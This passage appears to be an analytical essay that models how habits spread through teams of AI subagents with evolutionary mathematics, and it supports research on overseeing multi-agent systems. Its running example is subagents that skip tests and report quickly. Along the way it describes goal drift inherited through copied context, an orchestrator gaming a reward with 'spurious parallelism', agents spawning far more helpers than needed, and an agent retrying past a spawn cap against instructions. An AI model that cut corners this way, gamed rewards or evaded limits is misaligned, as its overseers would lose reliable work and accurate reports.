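If you ask one model the same question many times, its answers vary. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, found that the wrong answers nevertheless follow patterns that recur across models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that two models make the same errors more often if they share a developer or an architecture, or if both are accurate. More accurate models may therefore differ less in the errors they make.

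*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measures the resemblance by comparing forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The errors of each pair of models had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

Ten subagents on one model are presumably at least as alike as three models from rival companies, as long as they face the same situation. This reduces the variation within a team even when the habit itself is common. Suppose that, over many runs, a subagent skips tests a fifth of the time. If teammates behave independently, V in a large team is about 0.16, as before. If the conduct of any two teammates correlates at r, the average falls to

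V = (1 − r) × 0.16

With r = 0.77, V is about 0.037, less than a quarter of its earlier value. Nearly all subagents test in most runs, and nearly all skip testing in a few, so there is little variation among teammates for selection to act on. A person choosing between whole runs would still see plenty of variation.

The 0.77 correlation comes from forecasts, so it is only a rough guide to the size of the effect. Different briefs and tool results lower the correlation, but they are part of a subagent's surroundings, and offspring are less likely to inherit differences that come from surroundings than any other kind.

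### Four ways to start an offspring

In *Conversable Complexity*, Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues (2026) suggest treating prompts, memory files and configurations as the material that agents can inherit. Edits to these texts then act as mutations, and the model's original training is a baseline that all generations share. This is a proposal for research, not yet a finding, but it is useful for comparing the ways an orchestrator or a subagent can start another agent. A later section covers memory files, which outlast the agents that write them.

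A subagent that starts fresh from the template inherits none of its parent's habits, except those that come with its model and permissions. A newly written brief can pass on a habit, as it did for the orchestrator that had started skipping tests, but only if the parent puts the habit into words.

Requirements that the parent does state can lose force as they are passed on. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewer who notes that a document still lacks the security approval it needs before anyone shares it. The text for the next agent mentions the approval but calls it a formality, and that agent asks to send the document. Such requirements kept their force every time the experimenters passed them on directly, but lost it in 97 per cent of 72 trials when a model condensed them over several steps. The model simulated those steps within a single response,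 so chains of separate agents might do better. The agents also took the forbidden action in only 32 per cent of the trials, which again shows that agents do not always act on the text they receive.

In the same way, "run the tests after every change" could become "tests are available", which would produce a drifted variant even though its parent never skipped a test. Loose copying thus works like mutation, creating new variants but also making it harder for them to pass on their differences.

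Missing rules are an exception, because an agent that sees only a summary cannot restore a rule the summary left out. Salle and colleagues point out that later summaries build on earlier ones that have already lost the rule. The omission can therefore pass down a chain almost perfectly until someone goes back to the template or the user.

The two remaining methods give the offspring a summary of the parent's context or a full copy of it. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) compared summaries, full copies and brief-like notes in 56 small text games with hidden rules. In the reference case, one agent played eight rounds and remembered everything. In the other cases, eight agents played one round each, and the cases differed in what the agents received from earlier rounds.

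The scores below, out of 5, are averages over rounds five to eight for the model gpt-6.1-sol on the ten games where handing over lowered its scores most.

| What the next player receives | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing changes hands: one agent plays all rounds | 4.24 |
| The full record of all earlier rounds | 4.29 |
| A 300-character note, written from the full record | 3.47 |
| A 300-character note, written from the previous note and one round | 1.65 |

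A new agent given the full record of earlier rounds did as well as the agent that had played them. An agent given a short summary of the record did somewhat worse, and one given a summary of a summary did far worse. Over all 56 games the gap was smaller, 3.77 for the chain of notes against 4.41 for the single agent. Liu tried asking the writers to revise the old note, to mark what they had verified or to keep a list of open questions, but none of these instructions helped nearly as much as letting them see the record. The notes failed mostly because a rule could take several rounds to work out, and until then no one could write it down as a conclusion.

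Liu's games measure knowledge, and the best evidence on habits is the second half of the work by Menon and colleagues. They gave newer models the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted from its goal for 30 steps, and had them continue it for ten more with the original goal still in the instructions. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had kept to their goal when working alone, generally drifted further. The reasoning versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually recognised the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently, and only GPT-5.1 did so in a harder version of the test.

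A context can even outweigh a change in the standing instructions. When the experimenters reversed the goal in them halfway through, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing the old goal, which filled their earlier messages. But the effect depends on the task. In a simulated emergency room, where the agents ranked patients, most models recovered from an inherited record.

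*The Handoff Tax* (2026) reports something similar for programming. A stronger Claude model solved 78.8 per cent of the tasks alone, and a weaker, cheaper one solved 60.6 per cent. When the stronger model took over partway with the weaker one's full record, it solved 69.3 per cent. A summary raised this slightly, to 71.5 per cent, and so did a message saying that a different model had done the earlier work. Leaving out the record helped a stronger model taking over from a weaker one, but harmed a weaker model taking over from a stronger one. The full record therefore passes on both good and bad conduct, though part of the stronger model's loss may come from files that the weaker model had already changed.

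A fork in Claude Code gets a full copy of its parent's context, but whether it repeats the parent's habit depends on how the model responds to the copied text. A fork can't fork again, so it can pass the habit on only through a brief or a summary.

### How quickly a trait fades

The fidelity of a handover, q, is the probability that a trait of the parent is present in its offspring. If q is the same each time, and a lost trait never comes back, the trait survives k handovers in a row with probability

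q × q × … × q = q^k

If each agent passes its habit to the next with probability q = 0.8, only about a third of such habits would survive five handovers, and small differences in q would greatly change how many survive a long chain.

| Fidelity q | Survives 1 handover | Survives 5 | Survives 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 80% | 33% | 11% |
| 0.88 | 88% | 53% | 28% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 77% | 60% |
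| 0.99 | 99% | 95% | 90% |

Human parents pass on DNA far more faithfully, miscopying a given letter only about once in a hundred million times. Whether a trait copied much less faithfully can still spread depends on how many offspring its bearers leave, which the next section covers.

A high q can mislead, however. Suppose that 90 per cent of all subagents skip tests, whatever their parents did, because the model has a strong tendency to do so. Then q is 0.9, but nobody has inherited anything. We also need to know how often the trait turns up in the offspring of parents without it. Call this probability u. The slope h in the earlier formula, which measures how closely offspring follow their parents, is the difference between the two:

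h = q − u

In this case h is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. The likeness comes from the shared weights, as it did for the orchestrator and subagent in the previous section.

Measured values of q depend on what the agents are told to do with the text. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) gave the first agent in a chain a text with 12 facts and told every agent to reissue the whole text for the next. After six handovers, a strong model had kept at least 97 per cent of the facts in every format. A small model with 1.5 billion parameters had kept between 61 and 82 per cent. If the small model lost the same proportion of the remaining facts at each handover, its q would be roughly 0.92 to 0.97.

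The loss was very uneven across rewritings, though. When the small model had to put the facts into a fixed form with labelled fields, it lost a fifth of them in the first rewriting and then less than 5 percentage points over the next five rewritings. Using a single q for each chain is therefore a simplification, and most of the loss may occur when an agent first puts something into words.

Zeng's agents were told to copy everything. Orchestrators write for a purpose and leave things out, so Liu's games are probably the closer comparison. There, a correct fact in one note was still correct in the next 89 per cent of the time for gpt-6.1-sol and 87 per cent for gpt-6-astra. Facts absent from one note appeared in the next 14 and 15 per cent of the time, respectively, because the new player had worked them out. Subtracting the second rate from the first gives an h of about 0.75 for gpt-6.1-sol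 and 0.72 for gpt-6-astra, so heredity is present but imperfect.

How well a drifted variant is passed on depends on whether models copy mistakes as reliably as truths. In Zeng's chains, the small model copied both about as reliably. Zeng replaced one person's name with a false one after the third handover, and the false name survived the remaining three handovers in 83 to 100 per cent of chains, depending on the format, compared with 86 to 100 per cent for the true name in chains without the replacement. In Liu's games, by contrast, gpt-6.1-sol repeated a false statement in the next note only 60 per cent of the time, and gpt-6-astra only 49 per cent.

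The likely reason is that Liu's agents could discover that a statement was wrong by playing the game, while Zeng's had nothing to check the name against. Test-skipping can resemble either case, depending on how often the agent does it. An agent that still runs the tests now and then may find a failure and drop the habit, but one that never runs them won't see the evidence that would make it stop.

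Older experiments show how far a text can drift through repeated translation. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had small models translate short English texts into another language and back 100 times. In one news item, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off the lorry on a bend and wrecked a passing car. In the hundredth version, with Thai as the other language, a small car received $50,000 in compensation after a collision with a large rock. News texts lost facts four to five times as fast through Thai as through French. Stricter instructions and a lower temperature reduced the damage. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters and dated from 2023 and 2024. Zeng's results suggest that a strong current model would lose much less in plain copying.

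### Convergence without selection

Retelling can also push different texts towards the same result. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) started chains from 20 human-written texts and had models rephrase each text, continue it or take inspiration from it for 50 generations. They scored every version for toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length. For some of these properties, chains that started far apart moved towards the same value, which the team calls an attractor. They measured its strength by plotting each chain's final value against its initial one. A flat line means that the starting text makes no difference to the final value. Looser instructions produced stronger attractors, and toxicity had stronger attractors than length.

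The change in these chains comes from biased copying, though it resembles selection because one type of text becomes common and others vanish. Each text had exactly one successor, so the slope b in the formula is zero and selection contributes nothing. If models turn harsh texts into mild ones more often than the reverse, mild texts will become common even though they do not multiply any faster. Biologists call this effect mutation pressure when one form of a gene mutates into another more often than the other mutates back.

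Suppose 100 agents each brief exactly one successor, and 20 of them skip tests. A test-skipper's successor skips tests with probability q = 0.95. A careful agent's successor starts to skip them with probability u = 0.10, perhaps because the instruction got lost. In the next generation 19 agents skip tests because their parents did and 8 have newly begun, which makes 27. The share keeps rising until the new cases balance the losses, at

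u ÷ (u + 1 − q) = 0.10 ÷ 0.15 = 67 per cent

If 90 of the 100 had skipped tests at the start, the share would have fallen towards the same 67 per cent. After ten handovers, with each agent having one successor, the first group would be at 57 per cent and the second at 71. The starting share would by then hardly matter, as in the chains of Perez and colleagues.

Liu's games allow a rough check of this arithmetic. Given the measured rates for gpt-6.1-sol, 0.89 and 0.14, the share of correct facts in the notes should level off at 56 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for gpt-6-astra. Both chains reached about 50 per cent. The formula ignores the difference between easy and hard games, so an exact match was unlikely.

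The direction of the bias often comes from the model. In coding experiments by Saebo and colleagues, separate runs of GPT-5 mini all moved towards security, although they had no contact with each other. If a whole team of subagents gradually stops running tests, a similar shared tendency is the first explanation to rule out.

One objection is that biased copying might itself be selection if we look at sentences instead of agents or whole texts. *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a story that passed through 50 agents. The word "magic" survived almost to the end, while "learn" disappeared within a few generations. A word that agents tend to copy does leave more copies than one they drop, so the objection is fair for individual words. In a single chain, however, this is only survival without multiplication, which Bourrat calls weak selection.

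It does not cover cases where the model produces the common form afresh each time. Of the 27 test-skippers in the second generation above, 8 had careful parents, so those 8 did not inherit the habit from any earlier test-skipper. To tell the two processes apart in a real run's records, an investigator would have to trace each agent to the one that briefed it, then count how many offspring each variant had and how many of the new test-skippers had a parent that skipped tests.

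## Can one variant leave more descendants than another?

The offspring numbers in the examples so far were assumptions. In a real run, they depend on who decides how many agents to create. Lewontin's second condition, unequal fitness, holds only if the subagents' traits affect that decision.

### Who decides how many offspring an agent has

A fixed quota of helpers rules out selection. If the software gives every subagent exactly two helpers, agents that skip tests and agents that run them leave two offspring each. The slope b in the formula is then zero, however faithfully habits pass from one agent to the next. The 999 helpers that worked on Fermat's theorem had a fixed quota of zero helpers each.

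A cap, unlike a quota, still allows some agents to leave more offspring than others. Claude Code, for example, limits running subagents to 20 by default but doesn't reserve a share of those places for each agent. According to Anthropic, the error message at the limit includes an instruction not to retry, although spawning works again once the number running drops. An agent that ignored the instruction and tried again later could therefore leave more offspring than one that obeyed it. This is a deduction from the software's rules, and it may be rare in practice.

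In many systems the orchestrator decides how many subagents to create. In *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026), which presents a way to train research agents, the main agent chooses the number in each round. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that reads its subagents' findings and then decides whether to create more. The lead agent's instructions suggest one agent for a simple fact, two to four for a comparison and more than ten for complex research, so the number depends mainly on the question.

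When the lead agent adds subagents after reading reports, it creates them itself, so they don't descend from the subagents that wrote the reports. A subagent's conduct affects how many successors it has only if the lead copies something from it, such as its brief. Even then, doing better work doesn't necessarily leave a subagent more successors. If the lead reuses the briefs that led to quick, clean reports, subagents that skip tests leave more successors than careful ones. Careful subagents leave more if the lead sends two more agents with the same brief whenever a report mentions a failure, because they report the failures they find.

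The orchestrator may also be unable to tell which subagents did the work. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of training methods, lists free-riding as a recurrent problem: when a team shares one reward, a subagent that contributes almost nothing gets as much credit as the others. Likewise, an orchestrator that reused every brief from a successful team would copy subagents that contributed little at the same rate as those that contributed a lot.

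A user's budget limits total spending but often doesn't fix how the agents divide it. Budgets matter because, in Anthropic's data from 2025, multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as chats. If all agents draw on one budget, those that spend first get the most. If each has its own, those that spend less on their own work can start more helpers. Suppose each of the ten subagents has $10 and a helper costs $3. An agent that runs the tests spends $4 on its own work and can afford two helpers, while one that skips them spends $1 and can afford three. Skipping the tests then causes the difference in offspring, as Godfrey-Smith requires, although the user only wanted to limit the bill.

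A trait affects the number of descendants most directly when the subagent itself decides whether to spawn others. An agent with the spawning tool may delegate five times or not at all, so its readiness to delegate determines its fitness. A sentence such as "split the work among helpers and tell them to do the same" would lead agents to spawn more subagents and pass the sentence on in their briefs. An instruction to skip tests would not itself increase spawning, but it could spread by appearing next to that sentence in the same brief. This resembles genetic hitchhiking, in which a useless or harmful gene becomes common because it lies close to a useful one on the chromosome.

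### Why there must be grandchildren

Lewontin's third condition requires fitness itself to be heritable, so checking it means counting the offspring of the offspring. If none of the offspring can spawn, they all leave zero, so their fitness doesn't vary and can't correlate with their parents' fitness.

A depth limit can therefore make the condition impossible to meet. Codex had a limit of one in June 2026, so its subagents had no offspring. With a limit of two, subagents in the first layer can leave different numbers of offspring, and test-skipping can become more common in the second layer than in the first. But the second layer has no offspring, so fitness is not heritable and the change stops after one step. Three layers, the default in Claude Code, are the fewest that can satisfy Lewontin's wording, with parents in the first layer, offspring in the second and grandchildren in the third.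 The main conversation can't serve as the parent generation because there is only one, and a correlation needs several parents.

The limit applies to running agents. A brief that someone saves and reuses can have grandchildren in a later run.

### The Price equation for ten subagents

The formula V × b × h gave only the part of the change that is due to selection. Price's full equation has a second term for imperfect copying:

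change in average z = Cov(w, z) ÷ W + E(w × d) ÷ W

A parent's trait is z, again 1 for a test-skipper and 0 for a careful agent, so the average of z is the share of test-skippers. Each parent leaves w offspring, and W is the average of w over all parents.

Cov(w, z) is the covariance between a parent's number of offspring, w, and its trait value, z. Each parent's w and z differ from their averages by some amount, and the covariance is the average product of these two differences. It is positive if parents with the trait leave more offspring, on average, than parents without it.

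In the second term, d is the average trait of a parent's offspring minus the parent's own trait, which is zero if copying is perfect. E is the average over all parents, and multiplying d by w gives more weight to parents with more offspring.

Of the ten subagents with separate budgets, the two test-skippers leave 3 offspring each and the eight careful agents leave 2 each, for a total of 22, or a mean of W = 2.2 per parent. The covariance is the average over all ten agents of (3 − 2.2) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64 for each test-skipper and (2 − 2.2) × (0 − 0.2) = 0.04 for each careful agent, which is 0.16. Dividing by W gives 0.073, so selection adds 7.3 percentage points to the share of test-skippers.

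Now suppose the fidelity q is 0.8 and careful agents have only careful offspring. A test-skipper's offspring have an average trait of 0.8, so d is −0.2 and w × d is −0.6. For careful agents d is zero. The average of w × d over all ten agents is −0.12, and dividing by 2.2 gives −0.055, a loss of 5.5 points. After this loss, the share rises from 20 to 21.8 per cent. A direct count gives the same result, since 0.8 of the test-skippers' 6 offspring is 4.8, and 4.8 out of 22 is 21.8 per cent.

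The table shows the same calculation for other fidelities, in rounded percentage points.

| Fidelity q | Selection | Faulty copying | Share in the next generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | +7.3 | 0 | 27.3% |
| 0.80 | +7.3 | −5.5 | 21.8% |
| 0.73 | +7.3 | −7.3 | 20.0% |
| 0.50 | +7.3 | −13.6 | 13.6% |

Selection is equally strong in every row because the first term depends on how many offspring the parents leave, not on what those offspring are like. At a fidelity of 0.5, test-skippers still reproduce faster than careful agents, but their share falls by almost a third.

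The shorter formula divides the same change differently. With q = 0.8, its selection term is 0.16 × 0.45 × 0.8, or 5.8 points, because it includes only the gain that offspring keep. The other term, −4 points, is the loss that faulty copying would cause even if every agent left the same number of offspring. Both formulas give a total rise of 1.8 points.

*Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) makes the general point that selection can raise a population's average level of an unwanted trait even if no variant changes.

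Price's equation is an identity, so it holds for any two generations, whatever caused the difference between them. Someone who applies it to a run's records would still have to show that test-skipping caused the extra offspring.

### How faithful the copying has to be

A single step from 20 to 21.8 per cent doesn't show whether a variant that starts with one agent among thousands could ever become common. For that, let p be the share of drifted variants. Each of them leaves D offspring and every other agent leaves C. If careful agents still have only careful offspring, the drifted share in the next generation is

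p × q × D ÷ W

While the variant is rare, almost all agents are of the other kind, so the average W is very close to C. Each generation then multiplies the drifted share by q × D ÷ C. The variant spreads only if

q × (D ÷ C) > 1

A variant's share can grow only if its fidelity (q) times its relative fitness (D ÷ C) exceeds one. In the example, D ÷ C is 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5, so q must be above two thirds. If q is 0.8, the product is 1.2, and a share of 1 per cent becomes 1.2 per cent after one generation. If q is 0.5, the product is 0.75, and the share shrinks by about a quarter each generation.

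The break-even point in the table is slightly higher, at 0.73, because test-skippers already make up 20 per cent of agents there and raise the average they have to beat. The same effect limits how common the variant can become. With q = 0.8, its share stops rising when W reaches 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, which happens when 40 per cent of agents skip tests. The share rises slowly, from 20 to only 29 per cent after five generations, although the latest generation already has about 560 agents.

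The chemist Manfred Eigen found this limit, which biologists call the error threshold, in 1971 while studying how the first self-copying molecules could have evolved. A molecule that copies itself faster than its rivals will still disappear if too many of its copies contain errors. If a molecule has L letters and each is copied correctly with probability f, the whole molecule is copied correctly with probability f^L, so longer molecules need more accurate copying of each letter.

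The length of the instructions needed to pass on a habit matters in the same way. Suppose a habit works only if the next brief contains several separate statements, and each survives a handover with probability 0.95. With an advantage of 1.5, a habit that depends on seven statements can spread, since 1.5 × 0.95^7 is about 1.05, but one that depends on eight cannot, since 1.5 × 0.95^8 is just under 1. "Check the change by reading it" is a single statement, whereas an elaborate scheme for deceiving the orchestrator would need many.

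Copying errors destroy the best molecule in Eigen's problem, but among subagents, a failure to copy a bad habit usually restores the behaviour that the template prescribes, so a developer has reason to welcome it. In Liu's games, gpt-6.1-sol passed on a false statement only 60 per cent of the time, so agents with that statement would need at least 1.67 times as many offspring as the others for it to spread. A missing rule is more dangerous because the probability q that it is passed on can be close to 1, so a small advantage in offspring is enough for it to spread.

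A variant below the threshold can still persist if it keeps arising anew. Suppose that 5 per cent of careful agents' offspring start skipping tests on their own, while q is only 0.5. New cases then replace those lost to faulty copying, and the share of agents that skip tests settles at about 14 per cent. If both kinds of agent left equal numbers of offspring, it would settle at 9 per cent. Selection can therefore make a recurring fault more common even when the fault could never spread from a single case.

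The threshold also applies to a variant's share of the team, not to its number of agents. With q = 0.5, two test-skippers leave six offspring, three of which skip tests. Test-skippers' share of the team falls from 20 to 13.6 per cent, even though their number rises from two to three. Someone worried about how many agents are doing unsafe work would also want to know the number.

### When chance outweighs selection

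These results are all averages, and a team of ten can differ greatly from them. Even if the two test-skippers leave exactly three offspring each, the number that inherit the habit varies. With a fidelity of 0.8, there is a 34 per cent probability that four or fewer of the six inherit it. The habit's share then falls to 18 per cent or lower, even though selection favours it and its expected share is 21.8 per cent.

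The numbers of offspring will vary by chance too. One agent gets a part of the program that splits easily, while another requests a helper when all 20 places are taken. Biologists have a rule of thumb for such chance fluctuation in small populations. It multiplies the population size, N, by a variant's proportional advantage in offspring, s, where s = 0.01 means 1 per cent more offspring than the others. The variant's success depends almost entirely on chance if N × s is well below 1, while selection has a clear effect if it is well above 1.

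A formula that the geneticist Motoo Kimura published in 1962 shows why the product matters. In a population of constant size whose members each have one parent and copy it perfectly, a variant that begins with one individual reaches fixation, so that every member eventually descends from it, with a probability of about

(1 − e^(−2s)) ÷ (1 − e^(−2Ns))

Here e is the constant, about 2.718. If the variant has no advantage, the probability is 1 ÷ N, because each individual is equally likely to be the ancestor of all later ones.

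| Population N | N × s for s = 0.01 | Fixation without the advantage | Fixation with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.1% | 2.0% |

A 1 per cent advantage hardly changes a variant's chance of fixation in a team of 20, but makes fixation about twenty times as likely in a team of 1,000.

The test-skippers in the example have a much larger advantage, 50 per cent, but a fidelity of 0.8 reduces it to 20 per cent while they are rare. In a team of 20, N × s is then 4, so selection has some effect but still isn't reliable. If offspring numbers vary at random around their averages, a lineage that starts from a single test-skipper dies out about two times in three.

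In small teams, chance therefore outweighs weak selection, and it can make a harmful habit common as easily as a useful one. A rise in test-skipping from two agents in ten to four in ten is very little evidence of selection. The same rise in many separate runs would be much stronger evidence, provided the model's own tendencies don't explain it.

### Evidence that agents create too many others

Agents sometimes create far more subagents than a task needs. Anthropic found that early versions of its research system started 50 subagents for simple queries, and that spending too much effort on such queries was a common failure. In response, the developers added suggested numbers of agents to the lead agent's instructions.

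Training can also reward an orchestrator for creating subagents it doesn't need. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes how the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained an orchestrator with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and software adjusts its weights to make highly rewarded behavior more likely. Orchestrators tend to learn to do everything themselves during training, so Moonshot added a reward for creating subagents. But an orchestrator could collect this reward by starting many subagents without dividing the task in any meaningful way, which Moonshot calls "spurious parallelism".

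To close the loophole, Moonshot added a reward for subtasks that subagents finished. The total became

reward = λ1 × r_parallel + λ2 × r_finish + r_perf

The first part rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents, the second for completed subtasks, and the third for the quality of the final result. The factors λ1 and λ2 set the weight of the first two parts. Moonshot reduced both factors to zero during training, so by the end the reward depended only on the quality of the final result.

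Moonshot also limited the orchestrator's time in a way that gave it no advantage for adding idle subagents. The limit counted "critical steps", which at each stage are the orchestrator's own steps plus those of its slowest subagent. If the orchestrator takes one step and its slowest subagent takes 12, the count is 13. Adding 20 idle subagents leaves the count at 13. Splitting the slowest job into two equal halves that run in parallel lowers it to 7, as long as no other subagent takes more than 6 steps. The measure therefore rewards useful division of work, but it doesn't penalize idle subagents that finish early.

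Using more subagents can help. Moonshot reports that its swarm completed broad searches up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent, and that it scored 79.0 per cent, up from 72.8, for the accuracy and completeness of the items it found. But more subagents don't reliably bring more benefit. *SwarmBench* (2026) compared how many subagents different orchestrators ran at once with how much time they saved over doing the same work in sequence. Kimi K2.5 ran the most but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number.

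These findings show that a system can create more agents without getting more valuable work from them, but they don't show that one variant left more descendants than another. In Anthropic's early system and in Moonshot's training, the orchestrator created the excess subagents, which did not have to resemble it or create any agents themselves.

### A habit that every copy shares

Some models delegate more than others. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* warns that Claude Opus 4.6 strongly tends to use subagents, and may start them to explore code when a direct text search would be faster. *Prompting Claude Opus 5*, also from Anthropic, says that Opus 5 delegates more readily than its predecessors, which multiplies cost and time on small tasks. It recommends telling the model when delegation is worthwhile, or setting firm limits on delegation depth, the number of agents running at once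 and spending.

A tendency that appears throughout a model's copies most likely comes from training, since the copies have the same weights but different briefs and tasks. For example, Moonshot trained only the orchestrator and kept the subagents' weights fixed. No subagent passed anything on, but training still changed how readily the orchestrator spawned subagents. The method in *From Delegation to Coordination* trains both roles and assigns credit according to what each subagent's report contributed. Both methods change weights that every later copy shares.

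Within a run, selection cannot act on a habit that all agents have to the same degree. If all ten subagents start five helpers each, the team produces 50 agents in the next layer and 250 in the one after that. The bill grows quickly, but the agents don't vary in their readiness to delegate, so V and the selection term are both zero for that trait. The habit doesn't change the share of agents that skip tests either. If two of the ten skip tests and copying is perfect, those two leave ten offspring that skip tests and the other eight leave forty that don't, so the share stays at 20 per cent.

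Copies of one model will still differ in how often they delegate, because of their tasks and chance, but their offspring won't necessarily share these differences.

In a run that mixes models, subagents can inherit their parent's model almost perfectly if they use it by default, as in Claude Code. If the models also differ in how readily they delegate, the model is a heritable trait that affects the number of offspring. Suppose no brief mentions delegation, five subagents run on a model that typically starts three helpers, and five run on a model that typically starts one. The next layer has 15 agents on the first model and 5 on the second, so the first model's share rises from half to three quarters in one generation.

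## How does the rule on who may spawn whom affect a variant's chances?

In the mixed-model example, five subagents produced three quarters of the next layer because the software let them spawn. If only the orchestrator had been able to spawn, their readiness to delegate would have had no effect. Mathematical biologists have studied the closely related question of how a new variant's chance of taking over a population depends on whose offspring can replace whom. In the simplest case, any individual's offspring can replace any other individual.

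### Ten agents that can replace one another

Suppose a team always has ten agents. From time to time the software copies one of them, including its habits, and the copy replaces an agent picked at random. Nine agents run the tests, but the tenth skips them and is 1.5 times as likely to be copied as any other agent, so its relative fitness is r = 1.5. The statistician Patrick Moran described this process for genes in 1958, and biologists still use it as a standard model of a population of fixed size.

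The number of test-skippers changes only when a copy of one kind replaces an agent of the other kind. At the first step, the software copies the test-skipper with probability 1.5 ÷ 10.5, or 14.3 per cent, and nine times in ten the copy replaces a careful agent. The number therefore rises with probability 12.9 per cent. It falls with probability 8.6 per cent. The ratio between these figures is 1.5, and it stays at 1.5 however many test-skippers there are. The process works like a gambler who wins 60 per cent of bets, starts with one chip and plays until there are ten chips or none. In a population of N, the probability of fixation is

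(1 − 1/r) ÷ (1 − 1/r^N)

For r = 1.5 and N = 10, this probability is 0.34. A neutral variant, which is as likely to be copied as the others, has a probability of 1 ÷ N, or 0.10. A variant with half the fitness of the others has a probability of 0.001.

Even with a 50 per cent advantage, the test-skipper's lineage dies out two times in three, mostly while it is still rare. A larger team hardly changes this. Among a thousand agents, the lineage's chance of taking over is 0.33, although a neutral variant's chance falls to 0.001. For small advantages, Moran's process gives about half the value of Kimura's formula, because chance causes more variation in offspring numbers in Moran's process.

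### Populations arranged as graphs

In real populations, an individual's offspring can rarely replace just any other individual. Lieberman, Hauert and Nowak, in *Evolutionary Dynamics on Graphs* (2005), gave each individual a fixed position and drew arrows between positions. At each step, one individual reproduces, with fitter ones more likely to do so, and its offspring takes over a position that an arrow from the parent's position points to. Moran's process is the case where arrows of equal weight connect all pairs of positions.

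Many rules on who may spawn whom don't change a variant's chance of fixation. Lieberman and colleagues define a position's temperature as the sum of the probabilities on the arrows leading into it, so agents in hotter positions are replaced more often. They proved that a variant has exactly Moran's chance of fixation if and only if every position has the same temperature. In a ring of ten agents, each able to replace either neighbour, the test-skipper would still have a 0.34 chance of fixation.

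In a line of N individuals whose arrows all point right, each individual places offspring only in the position to its right, so nothing ever replaces the leftmost one. Its descendants eventually fill the whole line, and a variant that begins anywhere else gets pushed off the end, however fast it reproduces. If the variant is equally likely to begin in any position, its chance of fixation is 1 ÷ N whatever its fitness. Lieberman and colleagues showed that this holds for every graph in which one position has no arrows leading into it and every other position can be reached from it by following the arrows. If two positions have no arrows leading into them, the chance is zero, because neither one's lineage can displace the other's.

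A star can have the opposite effect. It has one central position, joined by arrows in both directions to many outer ones. A variant in an outer position can spread only by taking the centre and then, from there, another outer position. *Evolutionary amplifiers*, Hauert's EvoLudo tutorial, explains that the variant has a relative advantage of r at each step, and so r² overall. In a large star, a variant with a 10 per cent advantage does about as well as one with a 21 per cent advantage would in Moran's process.

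The square is an approximation for large populations. *An analysis of the fixation probability of a mutant* (Broom and Rychtář, 2008) gives an exact formula for stars of any size. For ten agents and r = 1.5, a variant's average chance of fixation is 0.47, compared with 0.34 in Moran's process. The chance is 0.52 for a variant that starts in an outer position but only 0.08 for one that starts in the centre, because all nine outer agents place their offspring there and one of them usually overwrites the variant at once. *Asymptotic expression for the fixation probability of a mutant in star graphs* (Chalub, 2014) later corrected the approximation for large stars but confirmed that they favour fitter variants. According to EvoLudo's *Evolutionary graph theory*, the average time to fixation grows without limit as a graph's amplifying effect increases.

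### Why the orchestrator is a root

If only the orchestrator can spawn, nothing can replace it, because all the arrows point outwards from it. The system then has a single root and works like the line with its fixed leftmost member. A diagram of an orchestrator and nine subagents looks like the star that amplifies selection, but in that star the outer members can replace the centre.

When only the orchestrator can spawn subagents, a subagent that skips tests has no chance of spreading that habit through the team, even if it reports quickly and its habits would copy perfectly. If the orchestrator starts to skip tests, every later subagent descends from an orchestrator with that habit, and in the model the habit is certain to reach fixation. Averaged over all ten starting positions, the chance of fixation is 1 in 10. Lieberman and colleagues make the same point about companies with a single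 root, where only the chief executive's ideas can prevail.

With real agents, the habit of skipping tests still has to get into the briefs. If the orchestrator passes it on with a fidelity of 0.8, about seven of the next nine subagents will skip tests. Selection does not cause this spread, because with only one parent there is no difference in fitness between parents.

The average of 1 ÷ 10 also assumes that drift is equally likely to start in any agent, which is doubtful. The orchestrator works for the whole run and reads the other agents' reports, so its context probably needs compacting more often than a subagent's does. If so, more drift starts in the one position from which it can reach every other agent. Someone with time to check only one agent's conduct would do best to check the orchestrator's.

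A single root protects a team from prolific variants but also removes selection against bad ones. In Moran's process, a variant with half the usual fitness almost never takes over, while under a single root its chance is 0.10, the same as any other variant's. In *Should tissue structure suppress or amplify selection to minimize cancer risk?*, Hindersin, Werner and colleagues (2016) point out the same tradeoff in tissues, where a structure that holds back advantageous mutations in small populations typically also lets more harmful ones accumulate.

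Codex had a single root by default in June 2026, because its subagents could not spawn others. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a user of Claude Code can get the same arrangement by setting the depth limit to 1. The setting is worth checking directly, because the documentation can be out of date. According to claudefa.st, when Claude Code first allowed nested subagents, its documentation still contained three statements that subagents could not spawn others, so a reader would have wrongly concluded that only the root could spawn.

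### When reports change the orchestrator

No subagent can spawn another agent, so the orchestrator is a root in the graph of agents, but text can travel in both directions. Suppose a subagent reports that the test suite is slow and that reading the code is enough. If the orchestrator accepts this and writes it into the next nine briefs, the subagent's sentence has reached the centre and spread from there to the outer positions. For that sentence, the team is a star with arrows both ways.

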